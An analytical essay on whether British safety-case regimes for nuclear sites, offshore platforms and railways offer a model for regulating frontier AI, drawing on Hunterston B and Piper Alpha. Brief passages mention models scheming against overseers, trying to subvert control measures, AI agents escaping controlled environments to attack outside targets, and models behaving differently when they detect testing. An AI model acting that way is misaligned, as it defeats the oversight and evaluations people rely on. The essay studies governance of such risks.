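# Nuclear, offshore and rail safety case regimes as models for regulating frontier AI

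## What a safety case is and why three older industries enter the debate on AI

A safety case is a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted this engineering method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted it later. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have become interested in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the few companies that train such models, have included safety cases in their safety policies.

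People who argue that frontier AI developers should produce safety cases often cite three British precedents: the licensing of nuclear sites, the regulation of offshore oil and gas after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and railway safety law. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names all three industries as places where regulators use safety cases to judge whether a company has done enough to manage risk. How good a guide these industries are depends on whether AI developers would be copying a kind of document or a body of law.

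### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that the yearly chance of a fatal accident stays below some figure. The argument is the reasoning from the known facts to the objective. The evidence is the material that supports this reasoning, such as test results, calculations and inspection records. The scope is the system, setting and period for which the argument holds. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. A file of test results or a checklist of good practice is therefore not a safety case, because it lacks an argument for why the results or practices are enough.

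One example is a 2020 decision about a Scottish reactor, Reactor 3 at Hunterston B. Its core had about 3,000 graphite bricks, which formed the channels for the fuel and for the control rods that shut the reactor down. Long irradiation shrinks and cracks such bricks, and enough cracking could distort the channels and obstruct the rods. In March 2018 an inspection indicated that the number of cracked bricks had passed 350, the operating limit in the existing safety case of the operator, EDF, and the reactor stayed shut. EDF had underestimated the damage because its forecasts left out the cracks that one broken brick can cause in its neighbours. The company wrote a new safety case, which is the subject of a report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020).

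Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model. They argue that the model is safe enough because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and they call this an inability argument.

| Part | Hunterston B Reactor 3 (EDF) | Imaginary AI model (Buhl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Control rods and fuel can move freely, and gas can cool the core, in normal running, in a fault and after a 1-in-10,000-year earthquake | The yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
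| Argument | A cautious forecast of cracking stays well below a level of damage at which the core still does its job | The model stays below a set of capability limits, and a model below them cannot cause such an event |
| Evidence | Core inspections, earthquake modelling, and a statistical forecast of 781 cracked bricks after six months against a tolerable 1,331 | Capability tests, a report from outside testers who try to draw out harmful behaviour, expert advice on where the limits should lie, a forecast of later improvements |
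| Scope | About six months of operation, then a fresh inspection and a new safety case | One model, open to anyone with a free online account, with monitoring of its use; a new safety case once the model improves past a stated allowance |

Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. For the reactor, EDF could express its forecast and its limit in the same unit, cracked bricks, and inspectors could examine the gap between them. The objective in the AI sketch is a yearly probability of one in ten million, but none of the listed evidence measures such a probability. The developer would have the hard task of arguing from test scores that the objective is met.

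The nuclear figures were flexible too. EDF's previous safety case had set the tolerable damage at 700 cracked bricks, and the company raised this to 1,331 after new analysis of the same ageing core. ONR's graphite specialist noted that EDF had shown no margin beyond 1,331, and so focused on whether the gap between that limit and the six-month forecast was large enough.

The scope of a safety case is particularly hard to set for general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, because harm occurs in those surroundings. They note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. A frontier model is more like the software than the aircraft. Its developer sells it as a component for products that the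 developer may never see, so much of the hazard analysis falls to the firms that build those products.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. It starts from a 2025 Google DeepMind safety case on the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. The paper concludes that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, and that frontier developers do not currently make them available.

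Under ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, a company is expected to show how it will control a hazard before the risk exists. At the design stage the safety case is mostly a statement of intent. Evidence is added as the plant takes shape, and the operator reviews the case, normally at least every ten years, until the plant is gone. Feakins and colleagues find that most work on AI safety cases instead starts late, with a finished model and a decision about release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the proof. On their reading, much of what AI researchers call a safety case is narrower than the engineering original.

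### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

British safety law makes a dutyholder responsible for controlling a risk, usually the person or company that creates it. The dutyholder, which at Hunterston was EDF, also writes the safety case. ONR inspectors in civil engineering, graphite and fault analysis reviewed EDF's case. They had EDF redo its forecast with new data from the neighbouring reactor, and compared the result with a prediction by ONR's own independent advisers. They also pressed the company on whether an earthquake might itself crack more bricks. ONR both reviewed the case and made the decision to let the reactor restart.

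ONR regards the dutyholder, rather than itself, as the owner and main user of a safety case, and expects the people who run and maintain the plant to help prepare it. The dutyholder may buy analysis from contractors, but it must be able to understand and act on that work, and it remains legally responsible.

Buhl and colleagues describe an internal process for AI developers in which one team writes the safety case, a separate team reviews it, and senior management decides. They also allow for outside auditors and regulators, but in the internal version all three groups work for the same company.

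The writer may not understand the document either. Barrett and colleagues warn that haste and AI-generated text can produce a safety case that looks coherent but that nobody responsible really understands. This is also a concern in the nuclear industry, where ONR now expects a dutyholder to disclose where it used AI in preparing a safety case.

### Safety case, safety framework and safety case regime

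AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which differ from safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and limiting the risks of all its frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and names the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one. A developer might use a safety case to show that it followed its framework for a particular model. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must then also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

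A safety case regime is a body of law that requires an operator to produce a safety case and a regulator to examine it. A company can write safety cases without such a law, as Google DeepMind did, but its management can still release the model if the company's own reviewers find the argument weak. Under a regime that includes the power of refusal, the regulator decides whether the model may be released.

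Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the document and the law as one thing. The claim that safety cases work in the nuclear industry may mean that writing out an argument helps engineers find their mistakes, or that reactors are safer because independent specialists can keep them shut. Both were present at Hunterston, where the reactor stood idle for more than two years while EDF assembled an argument that ONR would accept. An AI developer that adopts only the document gets, at most, help in finding its mistakes.

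Prescriptive law states the measures a company must take, such as building a wall to a minimum thickness or running a named test on an AI model. Goal-setting law states the result the company must achieve and lets it choose the means. Safety cases suit goal-setting law because a regulator that has not chosen the measures needs some other way to judge whether they are adequate.

Permissioning means that an activity may not start or continue without a regulator's agreement. It often accompanies safety cases, but it is a separate choice. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one option, that governments could require developers to submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to block a release, unlike the regulator that kept Hunterston's reactor shut.

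### The three British regimes

All three regimes build on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Each regime adds its own rules and regulator.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence, and ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant one, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. A licence typically carries 36 standard conditions, most of them goal-setting, one of which requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant can obtain a licence before finishing its safety case, once it has shown that its organisation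 is capable and its site suitable. The safety report that justifies construction can follow, but it must be ready before the company lays the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety. From then on, ONR can require the company to get its permission at chosen stages.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, and the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning jointly regulate offshore oil and gas installations as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The main rules are the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, which succeeded earlier regulations made after Piper Alpha. The company in charge of a production platform or a drilling rig must submit a safety case and may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted it. The regulator accepts or refuses the safety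 case itself, separately for each installation.

The Office of Rail and Road regulates safety on the railways, mainly under the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006. Companies need a safety certificate to run trains on the main line and a safety authorisation to manage the track. The regulator grants or refuses these after examining the company's safety management system, which is its standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks. The 2006 regulations replaced a set from 2000 and dropped its requirement that railway companies produce a document called a safety case.

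Buhl and colleagues say that in all three industries a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate. This description fits the offshore regime well. It fits nuclear sites loosely, because ONR can grant the licence first and examine much of the safety case afterwards. For railways, the legislation they cite dates from 2000 and has been superseded. A proposal to regulate AI "like" these industries could therefore mean several different things.

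Do advocates want to borrow the written argument, the goal-setting law, the regulator's power to refuse, or some combination of these? And did those features cause the safety that advocates attribute to them? Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

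## The argument from precedent and how advocates tell the history

Advocates usually cover the history of safety cases in a sentence or two. They mention that older industries use the method, cite a review article, and move on to how an AI developer might apply it. These short passages have been influential. Feakins and colleagues say that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both rely on the same two 2024 papers to define a safety case. The papers are the one by Buhl and colleagues and *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues).

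### What each text borrows

Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as a method used in "six industries in the UK", citing a 2016 review by Sujan and others. Their introduction does not name the six, but they do name industries when they want a particular tool. They take the idea of published assessment principles from British nuclear regulation, where companies can read how inspectors will judge a safety case. They take the risk matrix from aviation. It is a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity, on which a more severe harm is acceptable only at a lower likelihood. They also want outside experts to question developers in person, and point to the advisory committees of the American Food and Drug Administration, which hold discussions and a formal vote.

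Buhl and colleagues draw on more industries, mentioning nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles in their introduction and adding railways and onshore and offshore petrochemical plants in their discussion of regulation. They borrow these industries' division of labour, in which the company chooses its own safety methods and the regulator uses the safety case to judge whether it has done enough. They note that a government could also combine safety cases with liability, in which case a regulator would use the safety case after an incident to decide whether a developer had been negligent in releasing a model.

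The UK AI Security Institute relies much less on precedent. Geoffrey Irving set out its plans in August 2024 in *Safety cases at AISI*. He names no civil industry, and takes his definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. He spends more space on how AI differs from the industries that already use the method, for instance in how widely researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently capable model would try to subvert the measures meant to control it. In 2025 Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving published *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. The institute's summary of that paper, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), calls safety cases "a widely used technique" and cites four works, again without naming an industry. It says safety cases will probably be most useful, for now, in decisions inside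 companies rather than in regulation.

In October 2026, newspapers covered an essay in *The Atlantic* that compared AI with nuclear power. Its author, David Robinson, had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before leaving the company. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, presents the essay as a call for regulation. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, describes Robinson as asking AI labs to run like nuclear plants. These are separate proposals, because a company can copy a nuclear plant's working methods without any change in the law.

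The words Chen quotes, "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", concern working methods. Robinson was criticising what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives his reasoning that people will occasionally make mistakes and that several layers of protection keep a mistake from becoming a disaster. This argument for redundancy could be right whatever one thinks of safety cases, because a plant can have backup systems without a written argument that they are adequate.

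| Text | Industries named | Feature borrowed | Source given for its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | "Six industries in the UK"; nuclear and aviation for particular tools | Written argument, published assessment principles, risk matrix | None; the 2016 review supports a statement about use |
| Buhl and colleagues | Nuclear, aviation, autonomous vehicles, petrochemicals, rail | A regulator that judges the company's own argument | Practitioners' opinion and a British report on best practice |
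| Irving | Defence, for the definition only | Written argument | None |
| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues | None | Written argument, mainly for decisions inside companies | None; four works support a statement about use |
| Robinson's essay, as Newtalk relates it | Nuclear and aviation | Layers of protection and careful planning | None |

### The argument and its missing premise

Feakins and colleagues have tried to write out the reasoning that Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors leave implicit. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

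1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
2. Those industries offer useful techniques that carry over to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

Some advocates say that the experience of other industries doesn't support using safety cases for frontier AI if AI researchers keep the name "safety case" but adopt none of the relevant techniques.

Just before this list, Feakins and colleagues say the advocates rely on the fact that older industries have used safety cases "successfully". The list itself mentions only that the industries used them. An argument from success also needs the premise that safety cases made those industries safer than they would otherwise have been.

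Wide use is weak evidence for that premise. British operators of reactors and offshore platforms write safety cases because the law compels them to, so the spread of the method mostly reflects what legislators and regulators believed. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn up in one particular notation, but this measures only adoption. Britain's best-known inquiry into a failed safety case also concerns a military aircraft, an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people who wrote its safety case had failed to identify the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft. One crash does not prove the method useless, but it shows that the existence of a safety case cannot be taken as a sign of safety.

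The phrase "than they would otherwise have been" also leaves the alternative unspecified. Writers on the older industries usually compare safety cases with prescriptive law, but frontier AI developers mostly work under their own safety frameworks and publish test results. Proof that safety cases outperform design rules on an oil platform would not show whether they outperform a good safety framework at an AI company.

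Buhl and colleagues concede that there is a lack of empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, and add that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. In the nuclear industry, for example, severe reactor accidents are so rare that a plant will probably run for decades without one whether its safety case is good or poor. Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on weaker evidence, namely that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and that the Health Foundation, a British charity, described them as recognised best practice in a 2012 report. They also report critics' view that a safety case can give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write and review.

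Engineers who write safety cases can see whether the work uncovers faults in a design, so their experience is evidence on that question. They are less able to judge the effect on accidents that almost never happen, and many of them earn their living from the method. Experts are also not all satisfied with ordinary practice. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and experience has since led them to develop a more rigorous and critical version called Assurance 2.0.

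Most of the reasons Buhl and colleagues give for safety cases do not depend on history. Writing an argument down exposes its gaps and shows which conclusions must change when a safeguard stops working. Letting developers choose their methods avoids writing today's imperfect tests into law and puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the model. An AI developer could check some of these claims directly, for example by testing whether reviewers find more errors in a structured argument than in a pile of test reports.

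*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a review of the debate, reports sceptics' objection that writing a safety case distorts researchers' judgement, because their job becomes to defend the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who holds this view, would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. He also expects safety cases to have little influence on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has rediscovered an old complaint about "paper safety", meaning documents that engineers produce to confirm a decision already made. Both sides may be right, since the older industries have long known about this failure and still suffer from it.

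Feakins and colleagues criticize the other premise, that the techniques carry over. They find that AI researchers have changed some of the techniques. In one published template for AI safety cases, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into hard standards wherever possible, because fixed requirements are more objective. Feakins and colleagues object that this gives up the flexibility that led other industries to choose safety cases. A regulator may have good reasons to want fixed standards for AI, but it could not then cite the success of flexible regulation to support them.

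### The standard story and the dates

When advocates explain where safety cases came from, they tell a story of failure and reform. In Buhl and colleagues' account, industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because following rules did not push companies to assess the safety of a whole system. Safety cases then emerged as the alternative.

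The nuclear dates do not fit this sequence. The accident that shaped British nuclear law was a fire in October 1957 at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons. Parliament introduced licensing two years later with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale. The Act applied to a civil industry that hardly existed yet, since Britain's first commercial nuclear power stations, Berkeley and Bradwell, did not open until 1962. Civil nuclear power therefore had no long period under design rules for a series of accidents to discredit.

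The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated the early legislation, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. They cite Haddon-Cave's later report on the Nimrod rather than a nuclear document of the time. The Act does not contain the term "safety case". It gives the licensing authority power to attach conditions to a licence in the interests of safety, and the duty to produce a safety case comes from such conditions. The year 1965 is therefore a better date for the legal basis of the practice than for the first legal use of the term.

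The chemical industry comes closer to the standard story. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, killed 28 people. The company had removed a damaged reactor vessel and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which gave way. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated whether the assembly could bear the strain or consulted the relevant British Standard. Because the company ignored a suitable design rule, the accident is poor evidence that such rules fail when companies follow them. It is better evidence for a duty to demonstrate safety, since nobody had required the company to show that the altered plant was safe before restarting it.

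Such a duty became general for the most hazardous sites ten years later, under the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. The regulations also put into effect a European directive that followed the release of dioxin from a factory at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Operators had to send the Health and Safety Executive a written report on their major hazards and the measures that controlled them, but they did not need the regulator's approval. People in the industry often called this document a safety case, although the regulations called it a report.

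Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Training slides from NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, trace the "original concept" of the safety case to Lord Cullen's report on the disaster. That is fair for the offshore regime, but Feakins and colleagues date the nuclear industry's safety cases to about a quarter of a century earlier. The phrase "safety case" was in British legislation by 1992, in the title of the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. The "first safety case" therefore dates from 1965 if the term means the practice under a licence, 1984 if it means a general duty to report, and 1992 if it means the name in a statute. The first railway safety case regulations, in 1994, accompanied the privatisation of British Rail.

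The sequence matters because if an industry had run for decades under design rules and then switched to safety cases, comparing its accidents before and after might reveal an effect. Offshore oil and gas allows roughly this comparison. British civil nuclear power does not, because licensing was there almost from the beginning. In the chemical industry, the new duty arrived in stages and alongside other reforms. At most one of these industries came close to providing such a test, though the standard story makes it sound as if several did.

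### Three uses of history

Advocates of safety cases and their critics often misunderstand each other because they use the history for different purposes. Some look for proof that safety cases reduce accidents, some want to know whether companies and regulators can make such a system work at all, and others look for ideas to adapt. The same episode can be useful for one purpose and worthless for another.

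The claim that safety cases reduce accidents needs the most historical evidence. Supporting it requires accident records or evaluations that separate the effect of safety cases from that of better equipment, new regulators and lessons from the last disaster. None of the advocates' texts offers such evidence, and Buhl and colleagues openly disclaim it. Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation are persuasive partly because both industries have a reputation for safety. Even where that reputation is deserved, the safety might come from redundancy, training or near-miss reporting rather than safety cases.

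Showing that the system is feasible takes much less evidence. British operators have written safety cases for decades, regulators have reviewed them, and the industries have borne the cost. Private companies can clearly justify a complex technology to a public inspector. Buhl and colleagues use the precedents mainly to show feasibility, describing safety cases as a common means of checking compliance.

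For AI, however, feasibility depends on science as well as on institutions. When deciding on the Hunterston reactor, inspectors could examine the graphite and compare the damage with a limit. Irving wrote in 2024 that every approach to controlling risks from very capable AI rested on open scientific or engineering questions, and that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. He thought capability tests were sufficient for the models then in use, because they lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. That judgement quickly became outdated. By October 2026, according to Newtalk, Robinson was pointing to AI agents that had escaped controlled environments and attacked outside targets. Testing AI also poses a problem that inspecting graphite does not, because models, Robinson warned,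 increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently once in use.

The precedent is strongest where AI becomes part of a machine that engineers already know how to assess. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that work is well under way to put language models, including ones that interpret images, into self-driving vehicles. The maker of such a vehicle can define where it will drive and what harm it could do, and the car industry already has experience with safety cases. The developer of a general-purpose model has a much less definite system to describe.

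Past failures of safety cases can also supply design ideas, and the proal for "risk cases" is an example. Clymer and colleagues, who proposed them, cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice, along with Haddon-Cave's similar findings on the Nimrod. They suggest that an independent team write the opposing argument, that the AI system is dangerous, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial. They also suggest that regulators fund these teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding dangers as into arguing for safety.

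The International AI Safety Report has since cited this recommendation. Yet Feakins and colleagues point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The proposal therefore has no record of success in the industry it came from. It may still suit AI, where companies are under commercial pressure to release models and outside teams already try to break their safeguards. A regulator that wanted to adopt it would have to test it on AI systems and compare what the two sides found.

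## Goal-setting law and the change after Piper Alpha

British goal-setting law began as a response to the state of the country's factory rules. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens to review safety law for almost all workers except those in transport. At the time about 1,000 people died at work and half a million were injured each year. The committee's 1972 report, which Payne (2018) reproduces in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, set out the reasoning British regulators still use for preferring goals to detailed rules.

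### The Robens Report and the 1974 Act

Robens thought Britain had too much safety law. It had nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations beneath them. Rules from 1902 on making felt hats were still in force, as were rules from 1921 for a lead-making process nobody used any more. A new factory regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Parliament had legislated industry by industry, and Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, describes the result as several systems of regulation rather than one.

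The committee also doubted that more rules would prevent most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, only 50 of which they could trace to a clear breach of regulations. Most of the others came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. Robens added that a mass of rules led managers and workers to leave safety to inspectors, when the main responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

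The Robens Report proposed that, where practicable, regulations state an objective and leave the methods to documents that officials could revise quickly. The Asbestos Regulations 1969 already worked this way. They required employers to keep asbestos dust from endangering workers' health, and a separate note from the factory inspectorate gave the dust levels that inspectors would apply. If medical knowledge changed, the inspectorate could revise the note without waiting for a new regulation.

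The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 adopted this approach and set up the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The historian Esbester explains that general duties to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable" replaced detailed rules on matters such as the size of a machine guard. A general duty covers hazards that no regulation mentions, which is much of its appeal for a new technology. An AI developer under such a duty could not excuse a dangerous release on the grounds that no rule covered the danger.

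Robens still saw a place for detailed rules. The report noted that reported accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after regulations on the machines were introduced in 1965. It suggested that officials choose between a rule and a voluntary code by asking whether they could describe the problem and the remedy precisely, and whether either was likely to change. A rule requiring guards on presses passes this test. A rule requiring a named method for measuring an AI model's dangerous capabilities probably fails it, because both models and methods change quickly, while a fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents would pass.

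Robens also wanted to keep licensing mainly for high-hazard sites and activities, because wider licensing might lead people to think that the licensing authority was responsible for controlling the risk. Requiring a regulator's agreement before a reactor or an oil platform can operate is therefore an exception to the self-regulation that Robens recommended for most workplaces.

The Robens report has had critics from the start. According to Health and Safety Matters' *Lesson in safety* (2022), the writer Patrick Kinnersly accused it of spreading a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together, and Robert Baldwin, in a book on rules and government, called its view of rules and enforcement "distorted". The same article credits the report with cutting deaths at work to about a tenth of their former number. But goal-setting law cannot explain the whole decline, because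 Robens's own figures show that the death rate in factories had already fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the detailed laws that the committee wanted to prune.

### What happened on Piper Alpha

The offshore industry was slow to follow the new approach. The government extended the 1974 Act to offshore installations in 1977, but the Department of Energy, which regulated them, continued to rely on detailed regulations under a 1971 Act. In 1980, a committee under J. H. Burgoyne recommended goal-setting regulation and a single offshore regulator, which a majority of its members wanted to be the Department of Energy. The opposition spokesman Frank Dobson told Parliament that almost nothing had come of these recommendations by 1988 (Hansard, 1990).

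Piper Alpha was a North Sea production platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had to reconstruct the accident with much of the equipment on the seabed and key witnesses dead. Vielvoye (1990), a journalist who summarised the findings, traces the accident to two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One pump was out of service for maintenance, and workers had removed a safety valve from its pipework and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. When the other pump stopped on the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift tried to start the first one, unaware that its valve was missing. Condensate escaped and exploded.

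A permit-to-work system should have prevented this. Under such a system, a central office on the platform authorises each job so that one crew does not restart equipment that another has taken apart. The system failed on Piper Alpha, and the outgoing shift did not pass on the information either. Cullen found that this was not an isolated lapse. A worker had died in September 1987 after a similar breakdown, and the Department of Energy had successfully prosecuted Occidental for it. SPE's *Process Safety*, an engineering society's review of the disaster, notes that workers could also have prevented the accident by inserting a solid plate, called a spade, to isolate the pump.

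The first explosion cut the main power supply and disabled the control room. The diesel fire pumps did not start automatically because Occidental kept them on manual control while divers were working, a practice Cullen found on no other platform. Even if the pumps had started, scale in the pipes would have blocked many of the nozzles meant to spray water on the fire.

Risers, the pipes that carry gas between the seabed and the deck, then burst in the heat. They connected Piper Alpha to high-pressure pipelines, so the fire now had far more fuel than the platform contained. The managers of two linked platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were badly prepared for an emergency on Piper Alpha. Earlier reports had warned Occidental that a prolonged gas fire would be "almost impossible to fight", according to Cullen's later account in Energy Voice. Its managers had rejected underwater isolation valves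 and fireproofing of the structure as impractical and relied instead on shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system. The first explosion wrecked both.

Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for instructions. The fire made lifeboats and helicopters unusable, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead the men out. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea. Cullen concluded that some of the 167 victims might have survived if someone had told the men in the block to get out any way they could.

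A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster. Cullen judged the inspections of June 1987 and June 1988 "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety, because they missed obvious deficiencies. Dobson told Parliament that the department had only eight full-time professional field inspectors for 217 installations. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, evidently counting a wider group of staff. Cullen accepted that understaffing had done harm, but he also doubted that inspectors could ever learn how well a company managed safety by checking samples of equipment.

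### What Cullen concluded and recommended

Cullen's 1990 report criticised the offshore regulations for imposing solutions rather than objectives. The regulations had fallen behind the technology, and the official guidance discouraged alternatives. Under such rules, companies might put compliance ahead of safety and pass over useful innovations. *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, a Glasgow professor's article in the Independent, cites Cullen's view that the department's approach to legislation had held back offshore safety by "many years".

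These findings count against the old rules, but the accident itself, like the Flixborough explosion, is weaker evidence against prescriptive law. Occidental's workers failed to follow the company's own permit system, and its managers dismissed warnings about the risers. Neither failure came from obeying a bad rule. A detailed rule on isolating pumps could have prevented the first explosion if the crew had followed it. The disaster is better evidence that a regulator should examine how a company manages safety, which inspectors can do under prescriptive or goal-setting law.

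The inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. An operator would have to show that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them, that its system for managing safety was adequate, and that the crew would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. It would also have to audit its practice regularly. The regulator would review a selection of those audits and carry out further audits itself where it saw fit.

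Cullen wanted the new regulations mainly to set goals, but he asked for detailed rules too. Lifeboats had to have room for 150% of the crew, and each worker needed a smoke hood giving at least ten minutes' protection. The standby vessel, which waits near a platform to rescue survivors, had to carry two fast rescue craft. Cullen did not immediately require underwater isolation valves, but he asked operators to show that they had made adequate provision against the hazards of risers and pipelines. This roughly follows Robens's test, because the number of lifeboat seats is easy to state in advance, while the best protection for a riser depends on the layout of the platform and its pipelines.

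Cullen recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the HSE. Critics had long objected that one department both promoted rapid oil production and regulated safety. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production first, and had chosen the HSE "on balance". The government accepted all of Cullen's recommendations. In March 1991 it told Parliament that it hoped to transfer responsibility by administrative action before the end of April, with changes to the law to follow (Hansard, 1991).

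### The regulations of 1992, 2005 and 2015

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put Cullen's first recommendation into law. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) report *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), each safety case had to demonstrate that the company's management systems were adequate to ensure that it met its legal duties, and that its measures reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Existing installations could continue to operate during a transitional period, but after 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run one without a safety case that the HSE had accepted.

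The HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by that date and refused none, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many only after the company had committed to a major programme of improvements. The HSE may have refused none because the threat of refusal was enough to secure changes, or because it was reluctant to close installations. The figures alone cannot settle this, but they show that regulators used acceptance to negotiate.

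The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015. The 2015 regulations implemented a European directive that followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

| | 1992 Regulations | 2005 Regulations | 2015 Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | HSE | HSE | HSE jointly with the energy department |
| Meaning of a major accident | Mainly death or serious injury, major structural damage, or a helicopter collision | Unchanged | Adds major environmental incidents and loss of well control; drops helicopter collisions |
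| Keeping the safety case up to date | Company resubmits it every three years | Company reviews it at least every five years | Company reviews it at least every five years |
| Independent verification | Added in 1996 for safety-critical equipment | Included from the start | Extended to equipment critical to the environment |

The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* use the term "current safety case" for the accepted document and its later revisions. A company that wants to make a material change, such as to how it operates a platform, must first get the regulator to accept the revised safety case. If there is no material change, acceptance lasts for the life of the installation.

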